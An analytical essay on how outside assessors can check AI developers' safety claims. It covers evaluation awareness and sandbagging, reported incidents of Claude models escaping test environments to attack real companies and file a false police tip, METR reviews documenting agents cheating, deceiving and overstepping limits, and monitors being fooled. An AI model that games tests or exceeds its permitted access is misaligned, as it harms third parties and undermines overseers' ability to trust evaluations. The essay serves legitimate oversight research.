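*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behavior. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, cites a 2024 finding by the evaluator METR that, on certain agent tasks, elicitation made much more difference than the model version. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish capability results as lower bounds, along with the elicitation they used. It adds that elicitation can limit the estimated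 risk only under strong assumptions.

The argument is right about proof, but a safety decision may not require proof. A developer can make a limited claim, for example that people with a stated level of skill and resources will not get a model to complete a stated task. It is evidence for the claim if testers fail at the task despite having more skill, more computing power and a version of the model without safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse, provided that the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They doubt that current evaluations meet this condition. The condition also becomes much harder to meet if someone steals the weights, because the thief can then retrain the model just as the evaluators could.

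They do not apply the concession to a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out, or deliberately do badly on the test. Fine-tuning can recover some hidden abilities, but only when testers have examples of success to train on, and they have none for an attack that no human has discovered.

An absence claim is also more reliable when the test result is far below the dangerous level. If a model fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous one, only a very large improvement in elicitation would make the claim false. But the margin has to be wider than the gains that better elicitation could plausibly bring. In the CyberSecEval case, a score of 5% would have looked safely below a threshold of 50%, but better software took the model past 50%.

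Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has examples with and without such a margin. Anthropic judged that the model remained well below its human researchers at AI research and, "with some uncertainty", that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. But on a test of running influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed too easy for its scores to distinguish between strong models. A low score would have been better evidence, since the model would have failed even an easy test.

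Another approach is to test for abilities that a dangerous behavior would require. In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, Google DeepMind researchers argue that a model that can't work out its own situation or reason its way around oversight very likely can't scheme successfully in deployment. This approach doesn't require a test that produces scheming, but the argument gets weaker as models acquire these abilities, and it still depends on the tests revealing the abilities a model has.

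Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report's case about misalignment starts with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but one of its listed limitations is that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. The opposite mistake is to treat every gap in testing as evidence of a hidden danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that such gaps create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous capability exists.

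### How often models recognize tests

Researchers measure evaluation awareness by asking models directly, reading their written reasoning or examining their internal activity. These methods give different results because a model may be able to recognize a test without thinking about it, or may think about it without writing it down.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

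Li and colleagues use the argument from strong elicitation to treat these scores as an upper bound on awareness, since a model that can't tell tests from real use when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the question doesn't distort the answer and that the model answers honestly, and nobody has tested the second assumption. Questions that worked well for one model could produce near-chance results from another, so the researchers selected questions separately for each model.

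Written reasoning usually gives much lower figures. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the interaction as a test in under 5% of transcripts in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few remarks about being tested and describes the count as a lower bound, because models may recognize a test without mentioning it.

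A model's internal activity can reveal some cases where it recognizes a test without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's interpretability tools found signs of this recognition on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. The figure was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

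Models also seem to be recognizing tests more often. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a finding by the laboratory Neo Research that Chinese models rose within a few months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

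Anthropic's figures for its own models have risen too. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice, according to the system card quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figures for three earlier models were 32%, 35% and 36%. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the behavior changed, so readers can't tell whether the model would have acted better or worse in real use.

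### How much behavior changes

The clearest recent evidence that signs of a test can change a model's behavior comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Two Claude models were given a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. In one of two conditions, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and the added line was much more obvious than most clues a model would find in a test.

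Models can also do worse in tests than in real use, as all six models did in OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). The study compared safety tests with similar situations from real use, where agents ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions. The models that most often stated the wrong objective in their reasoning had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

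These results suggest that a model's behavior depends more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it knows about the test. An agent that believes a test measures persistence, for example, may push past a warning that it would obey while working for a real user. The same belief would make it look better on a test that does measure persistence.

Other studies differ on how much recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added and compared statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that these statements had little effect on benchmark behavior. Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions, so part of the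 apparent benefit of training against scheming may have come from better recognition of tests. These findings can all be correct, since the studies used different models and behaviors.

Some researchers change a model's internal representation of being tested instead of its written reasoning. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which this changed how often models complied with harmful requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of such effects vary between models. It also cites work suggesting that models that learned about safety tests in training may behave more safely during those tests without mentioning them. A judge who discards every transcript that mentions a test would therefore not remove the whole effect.

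Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalized awareness of being tested much more than earlier models did, but that this awareness had only modest effects on its behavior. So a high recognition rate doesn't by itself make a clean test record worthless, but the tester still needs evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't recognize the test.

### Why more runs of the same test do not help

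Repeating a test gives a more precise estimate of how often the model fails in that test. If the model fails more often in real use, repeating the test doesn't correct for the difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the evaluation differential. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and a developer claims it will scheme in at most 10% of real uses. If being tested suppresses the behavior by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%.

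With 100 test runs, the tester can estimate the 5% test rate to within about four percentage points, and with 10,000 runs, to within about 0.4 points. The rate in deployment is 20 points higher than the test rate in both cases, and the larger test only makes the tester more confident that the model meets the limit.

Mixing realistic runs into the test doesn't solve the problem if the tester reports only the average. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One behaves well in every test-like run and badly in every realistic run, while the other behaves well half the time in both. If half of the runs are realistic, both models score 50%. To tell them apart, the tester has to score each kind of run separately.

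The same problem affects the 3/n bound. Suppose a coding agent never deletes files unasked when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes a random share r of tests. As with a judge that misses a share r of failures, the bound becomes 3/((1 − r)n). If r is 16%, the bound after 1,000 clean sessions rises only from 0.30% to 0.36%. But recognition may not be random. If the sessions most likely to lead to deletions also look most like tests, the agent may recognize all of them and have no reason to delete files in the rest. The record would then be clean however often the agent deletes files unasked in real use, even if r is small.

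Variations on one scenario tend to share the features that give the test away. Anthropic did not publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, which used many versions of three extreme scenarios. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said the model often remarked that it was being tested in all three scenarios. Anthropic expected that the model also recognized many of the other tests without saying so, and did not trust the results to represent its behavior in real situations. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

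Test recognition weakens existence claims much less, because a deletion during a test is still an instance whether or not the agent knew about the test. A rate measured in tests can also be useful if the tester knows the direction of the bias. When a test makes failures more likely than real use does, the true failure rate in the test is an upper bound on the rate in real use. The six OpenAI models fit that pattern in the situations Hsu and Arnesen compared, but Fable 5.2 behaved better when told about the benchmark. Testers therefore have to measure the direction for each model and behavior, which requires evidence from real use that outside assessors usually lack.

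## What happened when developers' absence claims were examined

Developers hold records that outside assessors lack, such as transcripts of millions of their test runs. In 2026 Anthropic searched its transcripts for break-ins by its models and reported how many it found. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, reviewed conclusions by Anthropic and other developers about the risks from their models.

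### Anthropic's search for break-ins

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar events in its own tests, and it published the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, Claude was working on a hacking exercise with a fictional target. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into a real organization's systems.

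A fourth incident came to light in August. Anthropic (2026) explained in a September 9 follow-up that it had relied on an AI agent's search in July, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the missing set while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The July post had dated the earliest incidents to April, but this one happened in January.

The count of three for the 141,006 runs has held up so far. Anthropic mistakenly treated those runs as the only ones that could have had internet access, and reading them more carefully would not have corrected that error.

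| Model | Runs | What it did | Who outside Anthropic could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third-party systems | The affected parties |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | The company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | The public registry that hosted it, a security company it affected, and readers of the transcript |
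| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's application, then stopped | The company |

Each incident can be confirmed without examining any other run. An organization that learns when and how an intruder got in can look for traces in its own records, but it may have to be told first. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations in the July report by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

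Those records can show that a break-in happened, but they provide much less evidence of which model did it or why. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could examine its analysis. For the other incidents, the public depends on Anthropic's account and on METR, which agreed to an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

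In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, after a longer analysis, it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

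It also revised a more reassuring finding. In July Anthropic noted that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped attacking once it realized that the target was real. Researchers later restarted that run from various points to see what else the model might have done, and it continued the attack in most of the new runs. The original run had shown that the model could stop, but a single run could not show how often it would.

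### Whether there were other break-ins

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

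To confirm this negative finding, an outsider would have to know that the 481 million transcripts included every relevant run, the condition that failed in July. They would also have to know that the scan flagged every transcript containing a break-in, because Claude did not review the other 472 million, and that Claude recognized any break-in it read about and judged its severity correctly.

Finding all four known incidents again is some evidence that the search works, but not much. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard, the result doesn't rule out a search that misses more than half of them. Anthropic also knew about these four incidents before it ran the wider search, so they were probably easier to find than unfamiliar ones. An outsider would want to see the search tested on dozens of cases its designers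 had not seen.

A transcript in which a model argues convincingly that its actions are harmless is hard to assess for any judge that reads the argument. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have caught the main incidents. The monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning persuaded them, as it may have persuaded the model, that nothing real was at stake. Claude did find that incident in the wider search, so the two checks do not have exactly the same weakness.

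The failure rate also depends heavily on which runs are counted. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven out of 481 million is about one in 69 million. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built, the only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time. Most of the 481 million runs never put a model in that position, so their low failure rate is little evidence of how a model would behave in it.

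Anthropic had not been monitoring its tests closely enough to catch the January break-in when it happened. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it explained that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehavior this serious either, and none had included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

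The UK's AI Security Institute was in a better position when it found a similar problem in its own tests of Mythos 5, which it reported on August 4. It had deliberately turned on internet access for the tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 35%). Because the institute had run the tests itself, it didn't have to rely on the developer for either the total number of runs or the number that had gone wrong. The rate is for one hacking exercise with the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off.

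### The October disclosure

On October 9, Anthropic described a separate group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on what it could read. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified "to date" had minimal real-world impact.

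On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days later. The police had not known about the submission. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

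The evidence was already in the site's records, but nobody reading the tip had reason to connect it with an AI test. Once Anthropic told the police what to look for, they could confirm the case themselves. The public can't check most of the other cases this way, because Anthropic withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

These cases are consistent with the September finding of no other incidents of similar severity, because Anthropic rated them as significantly less severe than the break-ins. That rating is reasonable for a tip that went into a spam folder. But the finding did not rule out less severe misbehavior by Claude on the internet, and a reader who thought it did would have been proved wrong within a month.

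### METR's review of the sabotage risk report

In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, meaning act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with that conclusion but not with all of the argument for it.

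Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in Opus 4.6. METR agreed, and anyone who sees the assessment's results can check this claim. The difficulty lay in Anthropic's second claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from an assessment of this kind. METR marked its view of this claim as "Uncertain", and without the claim, the clean result would be much weaker evidence that the goals were absent.

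METR expected that the model could recognize many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how evaluation awareness affected its behavior. METR also knew of misbehavior that the assessment had missed. In its own tests of how long a task the models could complete, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although it used different detection procedures for the two. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating on a programming task is far less serious than a hidden plan to cause a catastrophe, but METR reasoned that if the assessment had missed some bad behavior, it might have missed more.

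It also pointed out that Anthropic had never said how often misaligned behavior would have to occur, or what kind it would have to be, to count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. Anthropic did test whether a model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it but users would eventually encounter it, which bears directly on how far anyone can trust a clean record. But Anthropic judged that it had elicited the model's ability too weakly to be confident in the result.

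The other major disagreement was about capability. METR considered an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own critical to the argument, but found very little evidence for one. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that, within three months, better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Three had originally called this likely and two had thought it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them to do so. Even without that problem, the survey would have counted opinions about the model, not its failures at a task. METR thought tests that could set an upper limit were still practical and recommended building them.

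METR also recommended expanding monitoring of Claude Code from 10% of use to nearly all of it. If the monitored sessions are a random tenth, a single harmful session has a 90% chance of going unmonitored.

Some of METR's confidence came from outside Anthropic's report. In a summary published on March 12, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is evidence against common, conspicuous failures, but weaker evidence against failures that nobody notices. Anthropic did not discover the January break-in by an early version of the same model until August, although the break-in happened in a test without the usual cyber safeguards, not in public use.

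Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, which readers could not see, and answered its questions on more than two dozen points. For example, METR had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. It dropped the objection after Anthropic explained the cause in private, so readers do not know what the explanation was. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, but the only redaction it obtained made one minor point about training vaguer, which METR said did not matter to its major conclusions.

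### Later reviews of Anthropic's reports

In May, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's case, about the risk of a catastrophe from models that automate research and development. Anthropic had concluded in February that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence was not enough to establish it. A staff survey was again a problem. The sample was small, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

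METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR notes that neither the claim nor the review applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

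By November, METR had much better access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

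*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public statement that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", with its less definite private report. In the private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement could have been true, but "not yet" implied a clearer gap below two than the evidence supported.

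Someone without METR's access could not have found this out, and still can't check most of it. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much is missing. But they have to trust METR's interpretation of the missing evidence, much of which METR said could plausibly be read in more than one way.

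METR does not always get such access. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic claimed there that severe, pervasive misalignment it had not discovered was "very unlikely". Reviewers who have only the developer's report can find gaps in the reasoning, but not a set of transcripts that the developer forgot to search.

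### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, describes a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether the AI agents working inside these companies between February 16 and March 16 could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them.

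METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. For example, the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The conclusion that the agents lacked these means is an absence claim about capability, and METR had found little evidence for claims of that kind in Anthropic's sabotage report.

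This time METR had gathered much of the evidence itself, using six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure (*Progress Report*, 2026). Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They did much worse at tasks that required stealth, strategic judgment or anticipating an opponent, skills they would also need in order to hide from an investigation. METR still expected the limit to rise substantially within months.

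METR also documented what agents had already done. It collected incidents from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests, and rated each by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond its instructions and how much it had done to avoid detection. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously, to finish the work or appear to have finished it. The incidents show that such behavior occurs, and METR could directly examine those from its own tests. For incidents disclosed privately, METR relied on what the companies had noticed and chosen to share, and it could publish only what they allowed.

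METR worded its negative finding about motives more cautiously. Outside artificial scenarios, it wrote, "we are not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power." This describes what METR knew, so a later discovery of such an action would not make it false. The wording suits the evidence because METR, despite having better access than almost any other outsider, couldn't include incidents that the companies had not found. Anthropic, for example, was still unaware of the January break-in when the study came out.

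The lack of known cases is stronger evidence if the companies' monitoring worked well. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the monitors by acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. The most capable models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR judged that evading the monitors would be very difficult for them. As long as models need to write down their reasoning, the absence of known cases is stronger evidence than the researcher's success alone would suggest.

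The companies had no right to approve the final report, unlike in some of METR's earlier work. They could still redact or anonymize information about themselves, and METR explicitly noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. To preserve its working relationships, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider particularly relevant. It also let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

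## Checking a developer's reported rate without repeating all its tests

Suppose a developer reports that its coding agent never deleted files without being asked in 3 million test sessions. By the rule of three, that record would support a failure rate of at most one in a million. An assessor who can run only 1,000 sessions can't repeat the test, but can check the report in ways that require less testing. Each of these still requires trusting the choice of inputs, the completeness of the record or the judge.

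### Spot-checking a committed record

The developer first has to commit to its results, so that it can't change them after learning which ones the assessor will check. It can do this by publishing a fingerprint of the whole record, computed with a hash function. In the usual method, a Merkle tree, the developer hashes each entry, hashes those fingerprints in pairs, and continues until only one is left. To show later that an entry was in a record of 3 million entries, it reveals the entry and about 22 of the intermediate fingerprints. Hashing an altered entry with those fingerprints would not produce the published one.

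The assessor then picks entries at random, asks for their transcripts, judges each transcript and compares that verdict with the recorded one. If 1% of the recorded verdicts are false, checking 299 entries gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false verdict.

If the developer falsified only a few entries, the same check is almost useless. Suppose the agent deleted files in 30 of the 3 million sessions and the developer recorded all 30 as clean. The measured rate should have been one in 100,000, ten times the claimed limit, but 299 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of finding a false entry. The assessor would need about 285,000 checks for a 95% chance. If the developer hid a single deletion, the assessor would have to check 95% of the record for the same chance.

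Spot-checks also can't reveal sessions that the developer left out before publishing the fingerprint, because every remaining entry may be correct. The omission can be an honest mistake, as it was when Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts. One remedy is to agree on a numbered list of tasks before the test, so that any gap shows. The list also has to fix each session's random seed, because otherwise the developer could rerun a task until the agent behaved well and record only the last attempt.

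Finally, the developer could forge the transcripts. An assessor with access to the model can check a transcript by rerunning the session with the same seed, but the output may differ even if the transcript is genuine. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that rounding in a model's arithmetic depends on details such as how the server groups requests, and one changed token can change every later one.

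### Interactive proofs for model evaluation

In an interactive proof, a checker with limited resources questions a more powerful party that it does not trust. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies this idea to an assessor checking a developer's reported rate.

The assessor decides how far the true rate may be from the reported one before the report becomes unacceptable. For example, if the developer reports a failure rate of 10%, the assessor may want to accept the report if the true rate is 10% and reject it if the true rate is 12% or more. The gap g between the acceptable and unacceptable rates is then 0.02. The method gives no guarantee for true rates between 10% and 12%.

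An assessor working alone generally needs on the order of 1/g² runs, because halving the sampling error takes four times as many. With the developer's help, the assessor has to evaluate only on the order of 1/g outputs. The simplest version works as follows:

1. The assessor draws a large sample of inputs and sends it to the developer.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them, judges the outputs and reports every verdict.
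3. The assessor rejects the report if the share of failures in these verdicts is too far from the claimed rate.
4. Otherwise, the assessor evaluates some of the inputs independently, chosen at random, and rejects the report if any verdict differs.

If the model fails on 12% of a representative sample and the developer reports 10%, at least 2% of the verdicts are false. The assessor needs to check 149 randomly chosen verdicts for a 95% chance of finding a false one. The developer could still hide a few failures, but that would change the reported rate by less than two percentage points.

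In practice, the assessor must also allow for the sample being unrepresentative. The paper's protocol uses 8 ln(2/δ)/g² inputs, where δ is the accepted chance that the sample is too far off. With δ at 5% and a gap g of 0.02, that is about 74,000 inputs. Sampling error and the tolerance in step 3 can account for three quarters of the gap, so the assessor can assume only that 0.5% of the verdicts are false and needs 598 checks. Couteau and colleagues also give a more elaborate protocol, whose advantage is that the developer sends less data.

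The developer's help saves the assessor from running the model and judging its outputs, but not always from collecting inputs. If the claim is about real users, the assessor has to draw the whole sample from real use, since a developer who supplied it could leave out the awkward requests. Couteau and colleagues prove that no exchange of messages can reduce the number of inputs needed below the order of 1/g² when the rates are well away from 0 and 1. A dishonest developer can send the same messages as an honest one, so the assessor can learn which rate is true only from the fresh inputs. The method therefore suits claims where inputs are easy to collect but outputs are hard to judge, for example because judging them takes a medical expert. It does little for an outsider without access to real conversations.

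### Shared seeds and disagreeing judges

The assessor can avoid collecting a large sample if both parties agree to use artificial inputs. They choose a program, called the generator, that turns a random number into a test input. Anyone who knows the number can recreate the input, so the assessor needs to generate only the inputs it checks, which number on the order of 1/g.

The numbers used to generate test inputs can come from a lottery draw held after the developer has fixed the model, the generator and the judging rules. Neither party can then choose convenient inputs, and a missing result is easy to notice. One draw can also serve many assessors and many criteria, because the sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of criteria. Measuring 100 criteria takes about 2.2 times as many runs as measuring one. Each assessor must still keep its choice of checks secret until the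 developer has reported its results.

The result holds only for the generator's inputs. If the probability of some set of inputs differs by τ between the generator and real use, the failure rate can differ by as much as τ. An error of one percentage point hardly matters to a claim that an agent completes 90% of its tasks. But to support a claim of at most one failure in a million, the generator would have to match real use to within less than one in a million, and the protocols provide no way to establish that.

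The two parties may also judge the same output differently. If they disagree on a share κ of inputs, the usable gap shrinks from g to g − 2κ, because disagreement can make an honest report look worse and a false one look better. With a gap of two percentage points and disagreement on 0.5% of inputs, the usable gap is one point, and both parties need about four times as many evaluations. If they disagree on 1% of inputs, no gap is left. For a gap of one in a million, they would have to disagree on fewer than one session in two million. They would probably disagree more often than that about which deletions a user wanted when the instruction was something like "tidy up this folder".

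Even when the method works, it certifies only the rate as measured by the developer's judge. It also assumes the limit on disagreement, which the parties have to establish separately.

### Little saving for rare failures

The amount of testing that the developer's help saves depends on how large the rate is compared with the gap. The table below compares direct testing with checks on a developer's record so large that its sampling error is negligible. The comparison allows a 5% chance of accepting a false report.

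| Acceptable failure rate | Unacceptable failure rate | Runs needed without help | Checks needed with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | About 6,800 | 149 |
| 10% | 12% | About 2,600 | 149 |
| 0 | 2% | 149 | 149 |
| 1 in 2 million | 1 in a million | About 30 million | About 6 million |
| 0 | 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 3 million |

Direct testing takes unusually few runs when the claim is zero failures, which Couteau and colleagues note as an exception to their result. By the rule of three, about 3/g runs without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below g.

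They also prove that the assessor must evaluate at least on the order of 1/g outputs, whatever the protocol. Their proof uses a claimed rate of one half, so it doesn't directly cover a claim of zero, but the argument applies there too. If a model fails on a share g of inputs, scattered so that the assessor can't guess where, its developer can send exactly the messages that an honest developer with a perfect model would send. The assessor can detect the difference only by evaluating one of the failing inputs. So if the test always passes a perfect model, the assessor needs about 3/g evaluations for a 95% chance of catching the false claim, the same as without the developer's help.

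For claimed rates just above zero, as in the fourth row of the table, the developer's help still reduces the work by a factor of about five, but 6 million checks are far more than most assessors can do. The 1/g² requirement for fresh inputs also weakens near zero, because the bound contains the factor α(1 − α), where α is the distance of the two rates from 0 or 1. When α is about as small as g, the bound falls to the order of 1/g.

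### Cryptographic proofs of model outputs

These limits apply to an assessor who can learn a verdict only by running the model and judging the output. A cryptographic proof lets the assessor confirm a computation without repeating it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a developer can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The developer can also prove the verdict if the judge is a program or another model, but not if the judge is a person.

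Solberg's system, Sable, proves that a model with published fingerprints produced a whole reply from a given prompt. The proof includes where the reply stopped and the random choice of each token, which must follow from a fixed seed. A developer therefore can't cut off a reply before the harmful part, or keep sampling until it gets a harmless one.

Such proofs have become much faster to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Sable took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model, or about 0.02 seconds per token. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times for other published systems.

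Solberg puts the price of a proof at 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, so proofs for 3 million such requests would cost about $192,000. Checking a proof takes 19 seconds on a single processor core, so 1,000 cores could check them all in about 16 hours. For short sessions with a model of this size, an assessor could therefore confirm all 3 million outputs without running the model.

Two features of Sable make it hard to use this way on a commercial model. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to expose weights the developer has kept private. Sable's proofs also apply to a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. On one set of texts, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Unless the developer deploys the whole-number version, the proved failure rate is for a slightly different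 model from the one in use.

Anthropic's system, FlashProve, hides the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default and does not check random sampling. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard.

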